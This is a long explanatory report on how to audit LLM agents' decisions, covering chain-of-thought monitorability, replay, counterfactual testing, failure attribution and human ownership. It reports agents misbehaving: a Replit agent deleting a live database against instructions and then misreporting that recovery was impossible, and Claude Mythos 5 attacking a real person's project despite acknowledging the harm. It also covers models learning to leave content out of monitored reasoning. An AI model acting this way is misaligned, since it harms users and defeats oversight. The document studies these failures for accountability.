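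By the end of 2026, the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning had worsened. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better initial training improves models' performance without written reasoning, and that later training can increase their control over what they write. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

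In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar trend from its pre-release tests of models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI found these omissions only when it explicitly told models to leave something out. It gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that a housing agent would conceal its reasons.

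Training also affects how reliably a model's reasoning records the basis for its decision. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally let automatic graders see the reasoning of some models during training. Anthropic made the same mistake. A grader that rewards convincing reasoning could teach a model to produce it whether or not it reflects how the model reached its decision. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

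Training might also improve the record. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that contains information about their final output, and found that the reasoning became more relevant to the answer. However, a text can predict a decision without causing it. If an agent wrote "income too high" before every refusal and never before an approval, the phrase would predict refusals perfectly, even if missing documents had caused half of them.

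The office may never see the full reasoning, because some providers send customers a summary instead, which a second model may have written. If the full reasoning included the payroll record's February date but the summary covered only the check against the income limit, the office's log would lack the most useful detail.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When a claimant complains, the office could give the agent the trace and ask it to explain the refusal. The explanation would be new text, written perhaps months later and perhaps by a different model. Even an explanation from the model that made the decision can be wrong. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a shortcut resembling a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer,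 it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Later explanations can still be useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a monitor gained more information when it could also read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. An investigator could use the model's answers to such questions as leads and check them against the log.

Models may also learn to explain themselves better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would have changed their behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. An office might therefore get a more reliable answer by asking "Would you have refused if the record had been four days old?" than by asking "Why did you refuse?" Rerunning the model with a four-day-old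 record would be better still.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which contained records of more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes without permission.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run the command without permission and had panicked when it saw empty results. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

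The agent was right that it had deleted the data but wrong about the rollback, and it made both statements in the same confident tone. Lemkin could check the second statement only because there was a backup that didn't depend on the agent's account. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

No database log could confirm or refute the agent's claim that it had panicked. The word describes a human state, and a model trained on human writing could use it to explain almost any rash action. Replit could act on the agent's access to a live database, but it could do little with its claim of panic.

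### The argument that unfaithful reasons are worthless

Someone could conclude from all this that an LLM's recorded reasons are worthless as explanations. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. To explain a decision is to say what produced it.
2. The reasons an LLM records are sometimes not what produced its decision.
3. A reader cannot tell from a recorded reason whether it is faithful.
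4. Therefore, a recorded reason does not show the reader what produced the decision.
5. Therefore, recorded reasons are worthless as explanations.

The experiments support the second premise well. The third mostly holds for someone who has only the text, with exceptions such as a figure that the model could have found only in the manual.

The step from 4 to 5 is too strong, because unreliable evidence can still be useful. If nine in ten of the agent's reasons were faithful, a recorded reason would be a good place to start looking for the cause, though it would not prove it. But the unfaithful reasons may not be spread evenly across decisions. Training a model to give acceptable answers rewards it least for mentioning an improper influence, so the unfaithful tenth might include the reasons recorded for many disputed decisions.

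The first premise is the most open to dispute. People often accept an explanation of a decision without asking what caused the decision. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote in 1929 that in difficult cases he waited for a hunch and worked out the supporting reasons afterwards. An appeal court reviewing such a judgment would ask whether the law and the evidence supported it, not what had gone through the judge's mind. If courts and officials may justify decisions with reasons that did not cause them, it seems unfair to demand more of an LLM.

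### Where the comparison with judges holds

This reply works if the question is whether the decision was justified. It was right to refuse the claimant who earned €2,300, whatever happened inside the model. The reasons are useful because a reader can check them against the payslip and the manual without trusting whoever wrote them. The reply doesn't help with the claimant refused on a four-month-old record, because no reason, faithful or not, could justify that decision.

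Even for justification, courts are stricter than the reply suggests. In *Ermakov*, a 1995 homelessness case, the English Court of Appeal did not let Westminster council rely on a reason in court that differed from the one in its decision letter. In 2019, the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Courts don't usually investigate an official's thoughts, but they may insist on the reasons given at the time and reject a pretext. The GDPR is stricter still, since it requires the explanation to describe what the controller "actually applied".

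The reply fails for causal explanation. Suppose two claimants send their evidence a week late, and the manual lets the office excuse lateness for a good reason. The agent excuses one claimant and refuses the other, and each letter cites the correct paragraph. Each decision might be justifiable on its own. But if the agent treated the claimants differently because one had a foreign name, the refusal would be discriminatory, and neither letter would show it.

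An investigator can reconstruct the run without knowing whether the agent's stated reason produced the decision. The agent wrote "income above the limit in section 4.2" at 10:14:19, and that is true even if the decision had another cause. The investigator would go wrong only by treating the sentence as a report of what happened inside the model.

The comparison with judges holds for answerability only if a person takes responsibility for the reasons. A judge who publishes an opinion has to defend it on appeal and is expected to decide similar cases the same way. When an agent writes a reason, nobody is committed to defending it or applying it again, and the next run may treat the same facts differently. A caseworker can take responsibility by checking the evidence, agreeing with the reason and signing the letter, which requires more than having the draft open for six seconds. The office then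 has a reason it can defend and apply again, even if that reason did not produce the agent's draft.

Answering for a decision can also mean preventing the same mistake from happening again, and in that case the cause matters. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. If the housing office took "income above the limit" to be the whole cause of the wrongful refusal, it would check the limit and the arithmetic and find both correct. The agent would keep refusing claims based on old payroll records.

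## Finding the cause of a decision from its record

The trace of the housing refusal doesn't show what the agent did with the February date. The agent may have overlooked the date or noticed it and ignored it, or it may have been going to refuse the claim whatever the payroll record contained. Even with a complete, unaltered log, an investigator can't tell which, because all three would leave the same entries.

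*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in software, one trace can support several causal explanations, and a team with a perfect record can still choose the wrong one. To narrow the possibilities, the investigator has to change something, run the agent again, and see whether the decision changes.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means giving the recorded input to the same model again. The simplest kind repeats a single step. If the office saved the full text that the model received just before it drafted the refusal, an investigator can send that text again and read what the model writes. No tools have to run, so the claimant won't get a second refusal letter.

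Replaying a whole run is harder because the agent may act differently the second time. If it requests the March payroll record instead of the latest one, the log contains no result for that request. The investigator can call the real tool or make up a plausible result, but can then learn less and less about the old run from the new one.

A perfect replay, which is difficult to achieve, would produce the same refusal word for word. This would be good evidence that the logged output came from the logged model and input, but it wouldn't explain the refusal.

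### Why the same input can give different answers

An LLM gives each candidate for the next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. To simplify, suppose the housing decision depends on one token, and "refuse" scores 2.75 higher than the only alternative, "ask". At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 94% of the time. At 0.5 it refuses 99.6% of the time, and at 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

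The office could repeat the random choices if it had saved the seed, the number from which the software generates them. It could also replay the step at temperature 0, but this would show the model's most likely answer, which may not be the one it gave in June. Some suppliers don't let customers choose these settings. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had to leave two of their four models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the default sampling settings.

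Even at temperature 0, rounding can change the answer. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because rounding would remove each 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. LLM servers make much smaller errors of the same kind. They process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which they add numbers. The office's request might therefore get slightly different scores at a busy time of day. This can change which token the model chooses only when two tokens are almost tied, but one different token can change everything the model writes after it.

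Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked the open model Qwen3-235B to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the server's calculations so that the batch no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary one.

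The open-source server programs vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes. An office that runs an open model on its own computers could use one of these, while an office that rents a model depends on what the supplier offers.

### What to keep for a replay

Suppliers also retire old models, and a rerun on a newer version would show only what that version does. To replay decisions for years, the office can use an open model and keep a copy of its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Otherwise it needs a contract that guarantees access to the old version.

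The payroll supplier's data may have changed since June too, so a replay has to use the saved result and not a new lookup.

The request may not contain all of the input. To save time, a server can keep the results of processing earlier text in a cache. Shah and Kathrotia report tests in which a harness cancelled part of an agent's work but the server kept the cached results. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these results changed a protected decision, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across several turns. They suggest that if a commercial API hides the cache from its customers, the log should at least note that it is hidden.

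| What to keep | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text of every model input | A hash can confirm a copy but can't replace the text |
| Every tool result as the model received it | The live data may have changed |
| The exact model version, or its weights | Another version may decide differently |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and seed | They affect which tokens the software picks |
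| The version of the harness | It assembles the input for each later turn |
| Details of the server and its cache, if available | They affect rounding and leftover data |

Most of the claimant's personal data is in the first two rows. Once the office deletes those rows, it can no longer replay the decision to refuse her claim.

### Changing one fact at a time

An investigator who can't replay a step exactly can rerun it many times and count how often each result occurs. Counterfactual testing does one set of runs with the recorded input and another with one fact changed. Here are some invented results for the housing refusal.

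| Input | Refusals in 200 reruns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 188 | 94% |
| Income changed from €2,140 to €1,620 | 12 | 6% |
| Section 4.2 removed | 180 | 90% |

Changing the income cuts refusals by 88 percentage points. To see how much of a gap could be due to chance, the investigator calculates its standard error. For shares p₁ and p₂, each from n reruns, this is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

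The standard error for the change in income is 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 83 to 93 points, so the income figure clearly has a large effect on the agent's decision.

Removing section 4.2 cuts refusals by only 4 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero. If removing the section had no effect, a gap of at least this size would still appear in about one experiment in seven. The investigator would need roughly 700 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point gap.

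The test rules out a large effect from section 4.2, which is odd because the agent cited that section as its reason. The €2,000 limit might also appear in the office's instructions. Or the agent might refuse any claim for which it finds no rule, in which case removing the section gave it a new reason to refuse. A better test would leave the section in and raise the limit to €2,500. If the agent was applying section 4.2, most of the refusals should then disappear.

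Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If the section and the instructions both contain the limit, removing either one may leave the decision unchanged, so the investigator has to change both together.

The 12 refusals at the lower income are worth reading one by one, because the income limit can't justify them. The payroll record still had its February date in those runs, so the agent may have refused because the evidence was too old.

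### From the agent's tendency to the refusal in June

The reruns show how the agent tends to respond to this input. They can be used to estimate how likely it is that the refusal on 2 June depended on the income, but they can't show what happened in that run. At the lower income, the agent refused 12 times in 200. So at most about 12 of the 188 refusals at the higher income would also have happened at the lower one, and at least 176, or 94%, depended on the income. The June refusal very probably did too, provided that the reruns used the same model, settings and input.

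With the seed and a deterministic server, the office could rerun the June decision with the same random choices and the lower income. This would come closer to explaining that one decision, but the result might be fragile. If adding a comma to the claim form reversed it, the investigator would again have to count outcomes over many runs.

The reruns also show that two claimants with identical files could get different decisions, since the agent did not refuse in 12 of 200 runs with the recorded input. The trace of one decision could not show this.

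### How AISI replayed its own incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. The model tried to slip malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, so this was a tendency rather than a fixed response to the task.

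During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI had the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning, but said in its first report on the incident that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the transcript up to the moment before the attack into a summary, as a harness does in long runs, and added facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model continued from this summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers gave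 the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

The researchers used replay with changed facts, adding up to 16 facts in random combinations and not just one at a time. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 facts added. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

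The attack therefore didn't depend on the reason the model gave for it, and nobody could have learned this from the transcript alone. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding reasons to continue its task. The experiment is limited because models sometimes suspect that they are in a simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason.

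The results also show that asking a model what it would have done can be misleading. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where their answers to questions stated that attacking would harm real people.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator can test every step of a six-record trace, but needs some idea of where to look in a run with hundreds of steps. Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent or step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

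In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table. As a result, the team answered five instead of six at step 19.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The paper compared three ways of using an LLM to identify them: showing it the whole log, showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

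Newer methods first work out how the steps depend on one another. DeFA has an LLM link each step to the earlier information it used, then traces suspected mistakes back to their sources and forward to their effects. Adaptive Influence Graphs, by Bakish and colleagues, builds a similar map of dependencies that an LLM agent explores, opening the original log where necessary.

| Method | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
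|---|---|---|---|
| Best original results (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Who&When, hand-built systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are probably higher because its errors were inserted deliberately, so each has a definite origin. On Who&When's ordinary failures, even DeFA picks the wrong step almost half the time. Its answer is a good place to start testing, but the office shouldn't treat it as a finding.

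Much of the progress since 2025 may have come from better models and tidier logs. Bakish and colleagues found that Opus 5 named the right step in 46.4% of the automatically generated systems' runs from the raw log alone. Two weaker models were right in only about 20% of runs, but this rose to 45% and 48% when software grouped each agent's consecutive steps, which added no evidence. Some of the errors may be due to miscounting. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log, but came within one step in 46.7%.

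### Disagreement about which step is to blame

These scores assume that each failure has a correct answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought had caused failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% had a mark from just one person.

Different definitions of the decisive step also lead to different answers. In the housing case, Deng and colleagues' definition would probably select the draft refusal, or perhaps the second payroll lookup, where the agent stopped asking for May. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a later step as decisive if the component responsible for catching the mistake misses it. If this rule covers people as well as software, the decisive step is the caseworker's approval. Correcting any of these steps could have prevented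 the refusal, so an office trying to avoid a repeat should examine all of them.

### What the log must contain to show where a fault began

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the input each one received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of failure from these logs in at least 21% of the runs. They collected 220 failed runs with full inputs and outputs and had an LLM agent investigate them. The agent found the decisive step in 30% of runs when given the full trace and in 17% when given only the outputs.

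Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent rerun the system from a suspected step to check its theory. This improved the result only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns are useful for testing a particular explanation, but here they didn't help the agent much to choose among hundreds of them.

A standard trace can show that a run failed but give almost no information about where the fault began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built runs in which one component chose a reference to the wrong record and later components correctly acted on it. With every field available, five models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they still detected nearly every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When Zhu and Pu removed only the field showing which reference the component had chosen, no model found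 the origin in any case. For the housing agent, the equivalent would be a log that records the payroll lookup but not the month it requested.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs that first went wrong in different places but left identical logs. The only correct answer for such a log is that the origin can't be determined from it. Two of the five models always named an origin, even when instructed to answer only if the evidence supported a single one. An office that uses an LLM to investigate should therefore make it cite the log entries behind its conclusion, and have a person check them.

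Better records can make the cause of a decision much easier to find. Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults into 120 runs and traced them back through different kinds of log. Their detailed records led to the right step in 98.3% of runs, compared with 10.8% for an OpenTelemetry-style trace. Without the links showing which text each step had used, the detailed records led to the right step in only 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, so real failures would probably be harder to trace.

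### Where research agents' citation mistakes begin

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied failure attribution to three open-source research systems. In these systems, some agents search the web, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A false statement or missing citation could originate at any of these stages.

The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support. An LLM compares the sentence with everything the last agent received. If the comparison shows a mistake, the method attributes it to that agent. Otherwise, it repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied the information, and continues back until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page. The LLM's verdicts on single comparisons matched people's for 76% of 50 test sentences.

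In Nvidia's AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the report's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the agents that write notes. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

This is surprising, because the note-writing agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. One reason is that many of the notes never reach the report. The order of the search probably matters too, because the method starts at the end and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a note-writing agent and the orchestrator both mishandled the same claim, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

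Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages in place of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so chance may account for some of the gain. Trying a fix is still a sensible way to check a diagnosis. The housing office, for example, could make the harness reject old payroll records, rerun the June claim, and see whether the agent still drafts a refusal.

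### Looking inside the model

A researcher with the model's weights could investigate the refusal more directly, using the method that van Dort and Heuss applied to citations. They could run the model once with the February date and once with a recent one, then copy the internal values at the date from one run to the other. If this made no difference to the refusal, it would suggest the model had the date but did not use it. If the office could also replay the June run exactly, the researcher could examine that decision itself. But so far these methods work best on short, simple tasks, and a benefits file may be too long and complicated.

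An office that rents its model usually can't try this. The supplier's API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not the model's internal values. Suppliers also rarely give customers the weights of their best models. Even AISI's investigation relied on more access than a housing office would get, including the model's full written reasoning and close cooperation with Anthropic. The office could ask its supplier to examine the refusal, but the supplier would then be investigating its own product.

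## What naming a human owner achieves

The housing office may never learn why its agent used a four-month-old payroll record to refuse a claim, because only the supplier can look inside the model. Somebody at the office still has to decide what to tell the claimant, whether to pay her and whether to keep the agent running. A named owner is a specific person an organisation has recorded as responsible for a system or decision, with the authority to change or stop it.

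### Five roles in one refusal

Suppose a product manager at the office set up the agent. She chose the payroll tool, wrote the agent's instructions and decided what caseworkers see before they approve a draft. She is one of several people who might have to answer for the refusal, and their roles are easy to confuse.

| Role | What it involves | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Decides how the system works and can change or stop it | Possibly the product manager |
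| Approver | Accepts or rejects a single decision | The caseworker, staff number 58 |
| Operator | Keeps the system running from day to day | A technician who deals with outages |
| Overseer | Watches the system's decisions and steps in when they go wrong | A team leader who reviews refusals |
| Liable organisation | Pays compensation and answers in court | The housing office, perhaps with a claim against its supplier |

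One person can hold several of these roles. The EU AI Act also uses "operator" in another sense, for companies such as the provider and the deployer.

A claimant can sue an organisation and hold it liable even if its AI system has no named owner. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt although the tribunal never identified anyone who ran the chatbot.

### What an owner adds to the log

The trace of the refusal shows that the payroll lookup timed out and that the agent then requested the latest available record, but not why anyone allowed this. The product manager might explain that the payroll tool often times out, that she allowed older records to avoid late payments, and that she forgot about the 60-day rule. Replaying the model could not recover that history. But she knows no more than the caseworker about what the model did with the February date.

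The caseworker can reverse this refusal but can't switch off the fallback, search the log for every refusal based on an old record or ask for those claims to be reopened. The product manager can do all three, and she can stop the agent if the fault turns out to be widespread.

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to record ownership as soon as they choose a model. Their audit trail would list the team that started the project, the owner of the live system and any authorisation the project needed. Naming someone in the log doesn't by itself ensure that they answer questions or correct mistakes.

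### When ownership is real

Whether the named person can do the job depends on five conditions.

| Condition | The caseworker | The product manager |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can reject one draft but can't change the agent | Can change the agent, but may need permission to stop it or reopen claims |
| Knowledge | Knows the benefit rules but not how the agent works | Knows how the agent works but may not know every benefit rule |
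| Time | Spent six seconds on this draft | Depends on how many other systems she runs |
| Access to the log | Sees the draft, and perhaps not the date of the payroll record | Can open the full trace |
| Succession | A colleague can take over the claim but can't say why she approved the draft | Her successor needs her reasons, her passwords and a list of known faults |

The caseworker's lack of authority over the system is enough to rule her out as its owner. She may not even be a real approver. If she receives 400 drafts in a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each, with no breaks. Checking the evidence properly might take ten minutes per draft. At that rate she could handle 42 drafts a day, and the office would need about ten caseworkers to do the work it has given to one.

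The product manager would be a more suitable owner, but the office would have to give her two things she may lack: the power to stop the agent without asking first, and a colleague in the benefits department who can reopen claims. The office could instead make the head of benefits the owner of the decisions and the product manager the owner of the software. That would better match what each of them knows, but each might then assume that the other was checking how old the evidence was.

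Handing over ownership is easy to neglect because nothing goes wrong on the day an owner leaves. If the product manager resigns in August and the claimant complains in November, the owner named in the log will no longer work there. The office should assign the role to a post, record who held it on which dates, and have each owner write down the reasons for unusual settings such as the fallback.

### Personal responsibility in UK finance

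British financial firms have had to name responsible individuals since 2016. According to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government introduced this regime when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take. Firms must also take reasonable steps to give incoming managers the information they need.

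A regulator has already used the regime to fine someone in charge of a computer system. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many people could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier that built the platform. The regulator did not need to show that he had written or even understood the faulty code.

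This standard suits LLM agents fairly well for the same reason. Nobody can expect a head of lending to explain a model's internal computation, but she can show which tests she required, what limits she set and how she responded to complaints. The standard also gives her a personal reason to keep good logs, since she may need them to defend herself. However, she may collect documents that would look good in an investigation while doing little to improve the system.

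It is still unsettled how the standard applies to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is responsible for it. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reports that David Geale, an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm caused by AI. The article adds that no enforcement case had shown what counts as reasonable steps when a model changes every week and contains parts the firm doesn't control. HCR Law asks whether a manager needs more than a general idea of how a tool works.

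In January 2026, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on individual accountability for AI by the end of the year, Linklaters reports. The committee's own report said that poor explainability makes it hard for managers to show that they understand and control a system, according to RPC's *AI in financial services*. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, and LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among their three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects.

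The FCA added a page about AI agents in November. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, even when another company supplies the agent. Firms must also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given the agent. The FCA tells consumers that they can approve every transaction or let an agent act within limits set in advance. If the agent acts within limits, the customer may not have approved any individual payment, so the firm needs a record of the limits and when the customer agreed to them.

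### Overseers and officials in public bodies

The AI Act focuses on oversight and doesn't require a named owner. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unusual results, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

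Article 26(2), as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could reasonably include time and access to the log. The provision doesn't cover who takes over when that person leaves, and Article 26(3) leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff. The Act requires a log to identify the person who checked a result only for remote biometric identification, under Article 12. Articles 12 and 26 have been postponed and will not bind benefits offices before December 2027.

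The power to stop a system gets more attention. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think its system presents a serious enough risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The duty falls on the organisation, but someone has to notice the problem and give the order. If the housing office has not decided who that is, the team leader may wait for the product manager, who may be waiting for the head of benefits.

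Some governments publish the job title of the responsible official. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which government departments use to describe their algorithmic tools, has a field for the role of the senior responsible owner. Australian government agencies appoint accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. In one statement collected by ANU Cybernetics, a department names its Chief Information Officer as the official responsible for carrying out the government's AI policy. That officer answers for the department's overall compliance and may know nothing about a particular agent. The second version of the Australian policy, in force since December 2025, therefore also calls for an accountable owner for each use of AI within its scope.

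A public register also needs a history. If the housing claimant looked up the responsible official in November, she would find whoever held the post then. In ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, for example, software checks the Australian agencies' statements every day and keeps the exact words that changed, so a reader can find out which post was responsible on an earlier date.

Australia may go further. Its parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), and the committee published its final report on 24 November. Recommendation 22, as paraphrased by Neely (2026) in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an AI agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. On this wording, a government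 could comply by making companies liable without requiring them to name anyone. The recommendation is one of more than 40, none of which is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

### Robodebt

Many people held positions of responsibility in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency.

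Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would spread the annual income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. It would treat the resulting A$13,000 as undeclared income, and the person would have to find old payslips to disprove it. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

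Robodebt involved no language model, and anyone could follow its arithmetic. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. The Commission found that Social Services had received internal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary.

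The Commission did not accept this division of work as an excuse. It found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that the head of the Department of Human Services did nothing of substance when she came across information about the scheme's illegality. In 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice as a draft.

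Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was creating false debts. She had the knowledge an owner needs but no power to stop the scheme. Her superiors had that power and did not use it, even though they were clearly responsible.

The named posts were still useful afterwards because the Commission could call the people who had held them, show them their own emails and ask what they had known. The Commission also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get a decision reviewed and a plain explanation of how the process works, and that the business rules be published so independent experts can examine them.

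### Many hands and the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. AI systems add more contributors. Ojewale and colleagues compare AI development to a supply chain in which one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third uses it. Failures often occur where one company's work meets another's. In the housing case, the payroll tool returned an old record, the agent accepted it, the product manager allowed this and the caseworker didn't check. Anyone responsible for one of these steps could truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others.

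Naming one owner can look like a fiction that hides how a mistake happened. It can also favour the strongest party. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

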